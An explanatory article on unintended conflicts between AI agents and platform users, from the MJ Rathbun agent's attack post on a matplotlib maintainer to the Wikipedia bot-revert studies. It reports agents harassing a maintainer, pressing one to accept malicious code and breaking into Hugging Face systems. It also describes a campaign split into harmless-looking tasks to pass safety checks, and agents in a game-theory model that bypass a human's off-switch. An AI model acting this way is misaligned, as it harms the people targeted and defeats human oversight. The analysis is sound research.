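# Unintended conflicts between AI agents and human users on online platforms

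## What counts as an unintended conflict between an AI agent and a user

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, as he recounted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

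An unintended conflict between an AI agent and a user occurs when the agent works against a person on a platform although nobody set it up to do so. An *AI agent* is a program built on a language model, or another learned model, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools or accounts. The subject also includes *bots*, which are simpler programs that act through platform accounts, usually by following fixed rules. Bots were editing encyclopedias and playing online games long before language models could do either. A *platform* is any shared online setting with accounts and rules, such as a social network, a wiki, a site where programmers host code, or a multiplayer game.

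A definition of "conflict" should not depend on what goes on inside a machine. An *adversarial interaction* is an exchange in which one party's actions work against another's aims, whether or not anyone meant harm. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers probed six agents for two weeks, takes a similar approach to mental words. In it, words such as "believed" and "refused" refer to an agent's observable behaviour and self-reports. An adversarial interaction may become an *escalation*, in which each side answers the other's last move with a stronger one.

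### Who controls what

Such a conflict involves four parties. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and is responsible for it. Operators choose the model, write or accept the agent's instructions, give it accounts and passwords, and can shut it down. The platform decides which accounts to allow, sets the rules and can suspend whoever breaks them. A *user* is a human participant on the platform who did not set up the agent. Users can reply, refuse, complain or leave, but they cannot change the agent's settings. The agent chooses its next step within the access it has, and some agents can rewrite their own instructions.

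Besides these four, there is the developer, who built the model or the software around it. Shapira and colleagues trace an agent's behaviour to the provider's training of the model and to the files and permissions that the operator added.

Control over these agents is incomplete in practice, even though this arrangement formally leaves somebody in charge at every point. Shambaugh observed that no central actor can shut down agents of this type, because they run on free software already installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. A platform can close an account while the program behind it keeps running elsewhere. Users often have to guess what they are dealing with. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, inferred the software behind the matplotlib account partly from the lobster and crab emoji on its profile.

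### Three forms of conflict

In a *direct conflict*, an agent acts against a particular user, as in the matplotlib case. This takes only one agent, and the user usually knows about it.

In a *conflict among agents*, the programs work against each other and users suffer the effects. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) found in *Even Good Bots Fight* that some Wikipedia bots kept undoing each other's edits, sometimes for years, although their makers had built them all to help the encyclopedia. They measured this conflict using *reverts*, which are edits that restore the previous version of a page.

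The *combined effect* is harder to see because no agent has to oppose anyone. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) describes auction "snipers", programs that bid at the last moment. Each one tries only to win an item for its owner. But newcomers who lose to a sniper become less likely to enter another auction, and the buyers who use snipers gain little or nothing, so the marketplace ends up worse off. In simulations, pricing programs have likewise learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other.

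The 2024 review traces such outcomes to three causes. Machines behave differently from people, so a group that contains them produces different results even when nobody notices them. People also cooperate less with machines than with each other, and exploit machines more. Finally, merely suspecting that machines are present can change how people treat one another. None of this is visible in a single agent's code or conduct, so combined effects have to be studied across the whole platform, whereas one operator can correct a direct conflict.

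### How an autonomous agent runs

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025 and that consists largely of ordinary text files. A language model alone takes in text, returns text and keeps nothing between calls. OpenClaw adds a *gateway*, a program that runs all day on the operator's computer or a rented one and connects the model to chat services, stored files, tools and a timer.

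On first launch, the operator names the agent and chooses its personality in a short dialogue. The answers go into several files, which the gateway sends to the model on every turn. One of them, SOUL.md, is the *persona file*, which describes who the agent is and how it should behave. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* recommends having opinions and looking for an answer before asking for one. It ends with an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learns.

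The agent keeps daily notes and condenses the lasting points into a file called MEMORY.md. Before the software compresses a long conversation, it prompts the model to save whatever matters. The next session starts with only these files, so a phrase the agent saved from one site can affect what it does on another a week later.

The model acts through tools. When its output contains a request to run a command, open a web page or send a message, the gateway carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted use of the command line. MJ Rathbun used the command-line program of GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, to propose code, comment and publish its blog.

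A timer distinguishes such an agent from a chatbot. In the version that Shapira and colleagues tested, the gateway prompted the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the agent returned a set phrase, which the software hid from the operator. Otherwise the agent could answer an email or run a program. Separate scheduled jobs ran at exact times. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the regular check has become an ordinary job that the operator can edit or delete. A new installation still creates one, which runs every half hour by default.

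An operator can therefore start an agent and check on it only rarely. The rules meant to restrain the agent are text as well. OpenClaw's standard sheet of operating rules, the *AGENTS.md template*, tells the agent to ask before taking any public action that its operator did not request. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) classes rules in the persona file as soft constraints, because they hold only as far as the model interprets them correctly. The paper recommends fixed permission checks when the agent calls a tool, but its review of OpenClaw's March 2026 code found none that met this standard. Without such checks, a *prompt injection*, a command planted in material the agent reads, can override the rules.

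Other designs require the operator's approval for some actions. Anthropic's Claude Duet also checks a person's accounts every few hours, but it needs approval before it sends a message or deletes a file, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*.

At least in early 2026, these agents did less unprompted than their design allowed. Shapira and colleagues report that humans initiated most of their agents' actions and that the agents readily went back to asking for instructions, even one whose owner had told it to act autonomously. Faulty timers explain part of this, but the pattern persisted after repairs. *OpenLife* (2026), a project to build self-directed agents on OpenClaw, first had to remove several defaults, including a clause against self-preservation and a tendency to stay silent unless addressed. MJ Rathbun's operator had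 likewise told it to set up its own reminders for almost everything. Operators seem to have had to ask for sustained independence, which matters when assigning responsibility.

Rule-following bots are simpler than AI agents. One that guards a wiki against vandalism compares each new edit with a list of patterns and restores the old version when one matches. Its programmer can read the code and work out what it will do with a given page. Wikipedia also requires such a bot to have official approval and its own marked account, and usually to wait five seconds between edits, or ten if its work is less urgent than fighting vandalism. An OpenClaw agent works from instructions that don't specify how it should respond. The 2024 review describes machines as predictable, persistent and harder to influence than people, which fits the vandalism bot well but is a poor description of a program that may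 rewrite its own character after reading a forum.

### Telling accident from design

An outcome counts as *unintended* when neither the operator, the developer nor the platform sought it at the time of deployment. This excludes spam, fraud and influence campaigns, which also use automated accounts and hurt users, because their operators seek the harm or a gain that depends on it. Examples include programs that click on advertisements to collect fees and accounts that pose as a popular movement.

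Whether a conflict is unintended depends on aims, but it is easy to judge it by effects instead. In their 2016 paper, Tsvetkova and colleagues sort bots into benevolent and malevolent by intended effect, yet they class high-frequency trading programs as malevolent because these make markets more volatile and cause sudden crashes. A crash, however damaging, is unintended if judged by aims, because traders run these programs to make a profit and don't plan to cause crashes.

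An operator can still be to blame for an unintended conflict. One who writes combative instructions for an agent and then stops monitoring it may well have made an attack likely without seeking one. Outsiders find it hard to tell this carelessness from malice, especially when the operator stays hidden. Four kinds of evidence can help, and MJ Rathbun's operator, who came forward anonymously, left some of each. Shambaugh examined this evidence in a later post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*.

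The operator's prompts are the most direct evidence of whether the conflict was intended. An instruction to attack would show that it was. The operator denied having ordered the post or read it before it appeared. The messages the operator quoted were brief, such as "you respond, dont ask me", but the operator chose which ones to quote.

A full activity log would show whether anyone saw the post before publication, but Shambaugh had only the public record on GitHub. The code request, the attack and a later apology all appeared there within one unbroken stretch of 59 hours, and the long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. This suggests a program was at work, though a person could still have been sending it instructions during those hours. Even a private log would need checking, because as of March 2026 OpenClaw kept its logs in a folder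 where they could be altered.

*Autoreflection* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, stresses that anyone with access can inspect the files from which such an agent draws its identity and memory, but these files are easy to misread. MJ Rathbun's file called it a programming god and urged it not to stand down, and Shambaugh considered whether the operator had written this or the agent had drifted into it by editing its own file. A third possible source is OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, which, in a copy from May 2026, offers a ready-made prompt that makes an agent rewrite its persona file. The results it asks for closely match at least six of MJ Rathbun's rules, including those on strong opinions, brevity and swearing. If that prompt was already in circulation when the operator set up the agent, these rules reveal very little about the operator's aims, and their machine-like style is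 not evidence of gradual drift. The guide has no counterpart to the rules about not standing down and championing free speech, which are also the two whose origin the operator could not date. Only a history of the file's versions would show who added them.

The operator's own account comes last, and it is least reliable when it is anonymous and late. The account in this case appeared six days after the attack, and its writer had a strong motive to play down any involvement.

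Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Only the first case would be an unintended conflict. These estimates are his own judgement, and he was the target of the attack, but he gives reasons on each side. A confident answer either way would require logs that nobody has released.

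### The kinds of evidence and their weak points

A study of these conflicts has to establish intent, and it needs other methods to find out how often they happen and what causes them.

Platform records, such as edit histories, cover millions of actions, but they show only what an account did, so analysts must infer why. Case reports supply detail that records lack, but they become public because something dramatic happened, so they don't show how common such events are. Field studies observe agents on live networks, where it can be hard to tell which accounts are agents. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but their conditions are artificial. In *Agents of Chaos*, the participants were trying to break the agents, so the results can prove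 that a failure is possible but can't show how often it would occur.

Simulations can also help predict conflicts, and control charts can help detect them early. In an *agent-based model*, many simple simulated actors follow rules while a researcher observes the collective result. In a *generative simulation*, the actors are language models. The usefulness of both depends on how closely the simulated actors resemble real people and real agents. A *control chart* plots a measured rate over time, such as reverts per day, and triggers an alarm when the rate crosses set limits, but it cannot detect harms that nobody chose to measure.

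## Why well-meant agents can produce conflict

### What operators fail to foresee

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton named five reasons why deliberate actions so often have results that the actor did not expect. People may know too little, or they may reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they ignore its later effects. They may act because a basic value demands it, whatever the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes and so prove false.

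Merton wrote about people, so in the matplotlib case his five causes apply to the operator. An operator can't reliably know how a model will respond to a rejection (ignorance). If the agent has taken ten rejections politely, the operator may stop checking, which is a mistake if the agent has since rewritten its persona file (error). Telling the agent not to ask before responding spared the operator some questions but removed a chance to stop the post (immediate interest). The rules about free speech and not standing down covered what the agent should uphold but left out the cost to anyone else (basic values). A warning that more such attacks will follow could be a self-defeating prediction, because if operators who read it add an approval step, the attacks don't come and the warning looks mistaken.

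Merton wrote about *unanticipated* consequences, which differ from unintended ones. An operator can foresee that an agent may attack someone, not want it to, and start it anyway. Merton's list explains why consequences surprise people, but it does little to explain that kind of negligence.

### Trouble in the system itself

*The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists complexity beside ignorance among Merton's causes of unintended consequences. The sociologist Charles Perrow made complexity central to his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that the staff cannot see at the time. If the system is also tightly coupled, each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack in which to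 intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident through several small failures, even with competent staff, and that extra safety devices can make this worse by adding more interactions.

In a recent case on GitHub, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a real attack on outside software and pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the model's hacking abilities. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds that test runs meant to be independent had become linked. Copies of the model coordinated through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. These unplanned links are a complex interaction in Perrow's sense. The coupling was loose at one point because a maintainer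 can leave a code change waiting for a week, but pressure on the maintainer works against that delay.

The political scientist Robert Jervis was more interested in ordinary side effects than in accidents. In *System Effects* (1997), he defined a system as a set of connected parts in which changing one part changes others and the whole behaves differently from the parts. Effects in such a system are often indirect and delayed. Two actions together may have an effect that neither would have alone, and the relationship between two parties may depend on a third.

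Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its owner can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant would barely affect other diners. If several hundred people used one, the booking site would show no free tables, even though many would be empty that evening. Restaurants might then demand deposits from everyone, including people who have never used an agent.

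### What changes when people and machines mix

Tsvetkova and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to groups of people and machines. In their 2024 review, they claim that the collective outcomes of such groups cannot be deduced from either human or machine behaviour alone.

The best evidence that well-meant agents can produce conflict comes from experiments that isolate possible causes. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes two. In the first, a group-formation game, researchers used bots trained on human behaviour. Mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots, so tests of each kind separately would have led to overly optimistic predictions about the mixture. In the second, by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, participants repeatedly played a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if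 both cooperate. Some faced a person and some a bot, and the researchers either told them truthfully which it was or lied. Bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but the advantage vanished once participants were told that they faced a bot.

Tsvetkova and colleagues sort these effects by the kind of situation the group is in.

| Situation | What the parties face | An effect of adding machines |
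|---|---|---|
| Competition | A goal they cannot share | On a Chinese lending site, automated investing prolonged the bidding without improving returns |
| Coordination | A need to match or avoid each other's choices | Bots that behaved slightly at random helped groups out of deadlock |
| Cooperation | A choice that helps the group and costs the individual | A few hidden cooperative bots increased cooperation in some experiments; bots that players could identify did not |
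| Contagion | The spread of information and behaviour | More activity, along with more misinformation, polarisation and verbal conflict |
| Collective decisions | Pooled judgements, as in votes or content moderation | More accuracy where machines add diversity, but less human participation |

The examples are a selection, by the review's own account, so they show that these effects occur but not how common they are. They also make it hard to call a bot harmless in general. Hidden cooperative bots, for example, work because people wait for someone else to cooperate first, but people who see many cooperators around them become more likely to exploit those cooperators.

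De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that social influence within a population of agents may override the values that developers gave each one. How people interpret a machine's actions also matters a great deal. Yasseri and colleagues warn against confusing what a machine observably does with the intentions people read into it. For example, a user who mistakes an automatic revert for an insult may respond as if they had been insulted.

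### Two small models

Very simple rules are enough to keep a conflict going. Suppose one bot changes the spelling on a wiki page to British, another changes it to American, and each visits once a month, on different days. Each bot undoes the other's change on every visit, so the page gets 24 reverts a year, and a thousand such pages get 24,000.

If one bot is sped up to visit every day, the total remains 24, because it still finds something to undo only after the monthly bot has visited. Two human editors would probably get tired of this and stop, or write to each other. The bots have no rule for stopping or for contacting each other, so they can go on for years, as some on Wikipedia did. The conflict persists, but it doesn't escalate, because the rate never rises.

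Escalation needs each side to respond to how hostile the other has just been. Let x(t) and y(t) stand for the hostility of two parties at step t:

x(t+1) = r·y(t) + g

y(t+1) = r·x(t) + g

Here r is how strongly each party responds to the other's hostility, and g is the hostility each adds regardless of what the other does. Take g = 1 and start both parties at zero. With r = 0.5, each side's hostility goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and levels off near 2, because a steady level h must satisfy h = r·h + g, which gives h = g/(1 − r) = 2. With r = 1.1, it goes 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64, reaches about 16 after ten steps and 57 after twenty, and keeps growing. If each step took half an hour, the default interval of OpenClaw's timer, twenty steps would take ten hours.

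If r is below 1, g affects only how much hostility the parties end up with. If r is above 1, even two parties with g = 0 will escalate without limit after one accidental slight, however small.

This formula is based on Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race model, described in *Arms and Insecurity* (published posthumously in 1960). In Richardson's model, a nation arms faster when its rival has more weapons and more slowly as its own weapons become a burden, and a constant term represents old grievances. The version above drops the separate burden term and uses discrete time steps.

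Richardson let the two sides respond with different strengths. If an agent responds with strength 1.5 and a user with 0.5, the outcome depends on the product, 0.75. Because this is below 1, hostility settles at 10 for the agent and 6 for the user. A calm user can thus keep a quarrel with an overreacting agent from running away, but not from being unpleasant. If a second agent like the first replaces the user, the product is 2.25 and hostility grows without limit. This also clarifies the claim in the 2024 review by showing that, at least in a model this simple, the result can be predicted from both parties' strengths together but not from either alone.

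Real exchanges are less regular. Hostility has no natural unit, and r need not stay constant. MJ Rathbun apologised after attacking Shambaugh, which could not happen if r were fixed above 1. There is some evidence that language models tend to escalate. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which agents controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, although peaceful options were available. It is unclear how far this result applies to a dispute about a code change.

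### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents have the same objective but fail to act together. One experiment demonstrated this by pairing a model trained on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an ambulance, with one trained on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

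*Conflict* happens when agents with different but partly compatible objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. This definition covers overuse of a shared resource as well as open fights. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In shared-resource problems, one agent's overuse often leads others to take more. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) applies the same idea to a shared energy reserve, where agents that each withdraw enough to meet their current demand can together leave too little for the group. Conflict can also escalate to sabotage, as it did between agents that Anthropic gave incompatible goals in the same codebase.

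*Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, and it usually harms a third party. In the standard example, pricing programs learn to keep prices high, which harms customers.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other, whereas greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. Some cases are hard to classify. The two spelling bots seem to be miscoordinating, because their makers both want a good encyclopedia, but they also seem to be in conflict, because their rules require different versions of a page and no version can satisfy both. An operator who sees miscoordination will look for a shared convention, while one who sees conflict will ask somebody to decide which bot should stop.

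The scheme excludes any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system, so it does not cover the attack on Shambaugh. It is better suited to cases where users are harmed by what several agents do to each other or together.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. Anderson's main argument is that this is not enough, because a group of agents may lack the safety properties that its members each have, and may also have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone.

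His clearest example involves deliberate misuse. A hacking group had Anthropic's Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to other copies of Claude, which carried them out. Each task could pass a safety check because the tasks were harmful only in combination. An unintended conflict could arise in the same way if, for example, one agent collected facts about a maintainer, another wrote a critical post and a third published whatever it found in a folder.

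Anderson's other main example is weaker evidence. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson takes this as a sign that the group made its members worse. But he concedes that an agent was unlikely to find the hidden message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring and used models made less likely to refuse requests. The agents may therefore have encouraged each other to do something they were already inclined to do.

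*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes more direct evidence. In one experiment, models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude worked either alone or in organisations of several agents. The organisations were better at reaching business goals than the single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another experiment the paper cites, changing only the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter the group's decision.

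*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves the point mathematically for *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let a human stop or correct it. The agent in the paper can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. It is unsure how much its action is worth to the human, who knows the value but sometimes chooses badly. Waiting helps because the human will usually block a harmful action. If the agent's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait as long as |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, where β measures how erratic the human's choices are. The agent therefore doesn't wait if it is too confident or thinks the human is too erratic.

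In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The limit is 0.5, so each agent on its own would wait. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the result is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the first and second campaigns.

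Suppose the second agent launches without asking. All that the first agent can now affect is the difference between running both campaigns and running only the second:

0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂)

The first agent expects this difference to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance falls from 1 to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16. Since 0.384 is well above that, the first agent launches too. If it waited, the manager might run only the campaign that the agent considers harmful.

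Both agents expect to do better if both wait (0.39 and 0.40) than if both launch (−0.10 and 0.10). But waiting together is unstable, because the first agent can raise its 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, and the second then does better by launching too. The only pair of fixed choices that neither agent would change on its own is for both to launch, bypassing the manager.

Corrigibility carries over to groups of any size if the values of the agents' actions simply add up, but Agrawal and colleagues consider this a fragile exception. If acting together adds a bonus of just 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 rises to 0.55, past the limit of 0.5. An earlier version of the paper illustrates the role of mistrust with two nations whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each side receives a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for their governments and 3 if both act. Agrawal and colleagues set the payoffs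 so that both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each system expects the other to do.

The proof shows that the failure is possible under strong assumptions. The agents decide at the same time, cannot talk to each other, don't learn, and can override the manager's switch. If fixed permission checks kept a campaign from starting without the manager's approval, the agents might still prefer to launch it but couldn't.

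### A criminology of machines, and the problem of prediction

In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should treat AI agents as participants in society, not only as tools that criminals use. He borrows from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that gives people and things equal weight in explaining events, so an agent doesn't need a mind to count as a participant. He describes agency as having computational, social and legal layers, and asks whether theories of crime developed for humans will still work when interactions between machines cause the harm.

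Campedelli separates three kinds of behaviour. *Deviant* behaviour departs from technical or social expectations without necessarily breaking a formal rule, *unlawful* behaviour breaks a law or regulation, and *criminal* behaviour breaks the criminal law. MJ Rathbun's post was at least deviant, since maintainers don't expect a rejected contributor to publish an attack on their character. An agent that systematically violated users' privacy rights would be acting unlawfully, and one that broke into their accounts would be acting criminally. The distinction is useful for platforms because most conflicts between agents and users never become legal matters, and he suggests that deviant patterns may reveal weaknesses before anything worse happens.

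A serious objection to these theories is that they explain events afterwards but predict very little. Merton's five causes fit the matplotlib case, but they would have fitted almost as well if the agent had posted a flood of apologies instead. Perrow expected accidents sooner or later, so a decade without one doesn't refute him. Campedelli mostly offers questions, and Jervis gives good reasons to look for indirect effects but doesn't identify which ones will occur.

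The objection is weaker against comparisons. If Perrow is right about slack, the same agent should cause fewer serious conflicts on a platform that holds its public posts for an hour than on one that publishes them at once, and a platform could test that. The small models make predictions that are even easier to test. The spelling bots should produce 24 reverts a year, even if one of them runs twice as fast. To use Richardson's method to forecast a quarrel, however, a platform would need to estimate how strongly the agent and the users it meets respond to hostility, and the agent's response could change whenever it rewrote its persona file.

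## The disputed evidence from Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia keeps almost every past version of its pages and labels bot accounts, so researchers can search its records for conflicts like the one between the two spelling bots. Two teams did this and reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagreed about what a revert means.

### Counting the reverts

Tsvetkova and colleagues examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They collected 6,627 accounts that looked like bots, mostly by searching for "bot" in the name, and confirmed 1,549 of them by checking their user pages. To find reverts, they computed a hash, a short code calculated from the text, for each article after every edit. When an old hash reappeared, an edit had restored an old version.

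Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Bots averaged 24 such reverts on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia.

These averages mostly reflect how much bots edit. On English Wikipedia, reverts between bots amounted to 0.2% of the bots' edits, compared with 7.9% for humans. The average for Portuguese bots was nearly eight times that for German bots, but as a share of edits the figures were 0.6% and 0.4%. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves point out that the higher counts don't mean bots fight more than people.

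They were more interested in how a dispute develops. For any two editors, i and j, they defined a trajectory y that starts at 0, rises by 1 when i reverts j and falls by 1 when j reverts i. Suppose bots A and B revert each other in the order A, B, A, A, B, A, with 30 days between reverts. Then y goes 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2. Three measures describe this path:

- *Latency* is the average logarithm (base 10) of the seconds between reverts. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the latency is about 6.4. Taking logarithms keeps one very long gap from dominating the average.
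- *Imbalance* is the difference between the two sides' reverts divided by their total. A made four and B made two, so it is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.
- *Reciprocity* is how often the turn passed from one side to the other, out of all the times it could have. Here it passed four times out of five, which gives 0.8.

If a person instead reverts somebody six times at ten-minute intervals and gets no response, y rises straight to 6. The latency is only 2.8, the imbalance is 1 and the reciprocity is 0.

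Tsvetkova and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort pairs with more than five reverts into four types. The shares for English Wikipedia were as follows.

| Type | Path of y | Bot pairs | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast unbalanced | Climbs steeply | 20% | 43% |
| Slow unbalanced | Climbs gradually | 28% | 14% |
| Somewhat balanced | Moves up and down, with one side often ahead | 40% | 19% |
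| Well balanced | Zigzags around zero | 12% | 23% |

Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that conflicts between bots are slower and more balanced than conflicts between people. The first point is well supported. Gaps between bots' reverts were typically about a month, whereas those between humans' reverts peaked at two minutes, a day and a year. The second point is weaker, at least in English, where well-balanced exchanges were almost twice as common among humans. Bots' exchanges were more balanced only when both balanced types are added together (52% against 42% for humans). One standard test also indicated that the data don't fall into natural groups, and the researchers present their four types of exchange only as a way to compare bots with people.

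A more basic problem is that a trajectory follows two editors across all articles, so the six reverts in the example could have happened on six different pages. In that case, neither bot would have undone the other's revert.

### Reading the reverts in context

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the study with new data and rejected its main conclusion. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years, which helped them interpret what bots were doing. Halfaker also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, so readers might suspect him of favouring its rules, but the pair published their code and data for others to check.

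They found 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions up to the end of 2016. Most did not look like fights. Half of the reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old, and in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on that page.

Geiger and Halfaker then read individual cases, looking at what each bot had changed, what its operator had built it to do and what editors had written about it. One case involved a *redirect*, a page that sends readers from an alternative title to the article. In 2009, an editor renamed the article on Japan–United States relations by adding spaces around the dash. An older redirect now led to another redirect instead of the article, so Xqbot pointed it at the new title. Later that year, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the redirect back to the original title. This restored the redirect's earlier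 text exactly, so it counts as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. But both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and any disagreement would have been between the two editors.

The researchers could not read every case, so they used edit summaries, the short notes in which bots describe each edit. They wrote more than 60 search patterns for different kinds of work, checked random samples of the matches and refined the patterns. In English articles, 45% of reverts between bots were redirect repairs and 49% were work on links between language editions. They identified 1.39% as fights and could not classify 1.07%. Most of the rest was also routine work, such as removing a page's lock notice after the lock had expired.

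Edit summaries aren't fully reliable, because a bot writes whatever its programmer specified. One faulty bot deleted references with a summary describing the edit as a rescue of those references. The random samples reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

Geiger and Halfaker estimate from this classification that at most 4% of the reverts were conflicts, and more likely about 0.5%. The lower figure counts only reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit, were part of a repeated exchange on one page, and did not match a pattern for routine work.

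Geiger and Halfaker's count of conflicts depends heavily on the last condition. Their table shows that 30,642 reverts, about 5.5% of the total, met the first two, and more than half of these involved language links. They exclude such links because they think the bots were keeping up with editors who renamed articles back and forth. Tsvetkova and colleagues had suggested that the language editions followed slightly different naming rules. If so, some of these bots were working against each other. This can't be settled from edit summaries, which give the type of work but not the reason another bot undid it. It would require checking a sample of these exchanges to see whether a renaming came before each revert. Even if all 30,642 reverts were conflicts, they would still be a small minority.

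### The Addbot case

The clearest example of a misleading revert count comes from a bot called Addbot. Each Wikipedia article used to contain a hidden list of links to its counterparts in other languages, which dozens of bots kept up to date. In 2013 the links moved to a shared database, Wikidata, which made the lists redundant.

Adam Shoreland, who worked for the German Wikimedia association, proposed that Addbot delete each list once Wikidata held the same links. English Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, the committee that reviews bots, agreed within two days. Shoreland also obtained approval from other language editions and set up a public page to track the work. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots to English Wikipedia, and nobody raised a major objection. (Geiger and Halfaker count only 99,694 reverts between bots in English articles for all of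 2013, so the larger figure presumably includes other kinds of pages.)

The first study's data end before Addbot's work, so Addbot did not inflate its results. But the same method would have recorded that work as by far the largest bot fight in Wikipedia's history, and an automatic alarm based on revert counts would have gone off for nearly three weeks.

Conflict can also produce few or no reverts. When editors objected to how a bot called Mathbot linked to certain pages, the argument lasted two months and ran to 17,500 words, nearly all of it on discussion pages.

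### What survives of the first study

Some bots did repeatedly undo each other's edits, including Mathbot and FrescoBot. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a longer form than necessary. FrescoBot shortened such links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This produced 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. The model of the two spelling bots predicts almost the same number. If FrescoBot ran every six weeks, it made about 20 visits in those 30 months, and two reverts per visit gives 40.

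Bots could also revert each other quickly. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it should have repaired. AnomieBOT restored them and CyberBot II deleted them again, 41 times in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. Across 15 pages, the two bots reverted each other 396 times. Their operators agreed about what the bots should do. After complaints, CyberBot II's operator switched it off and fixed the bug.

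A third fight began after editors decided to rename a category of video games. An administrator gave Cydebot the new name but forgot to remove an old instruction that RussBot followed. RussBot moved the articles back to the old category, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's operator was watching closely and soon corrected the instruction.

The first study was right that well-meant bots can work against each other, but wrong to treat reverts as a measure of how often this happens. Most of the reverts that Tsvetkova and colleagues found came from bots that maintained language links, and they believed that the conflict ended when Wikidata took over those links in 2013. Reverts between bots in English articles did fall, to 13,245 in 2016. But most of these reverts were routine work, so the drop is weak evidence that real fights became rarer.

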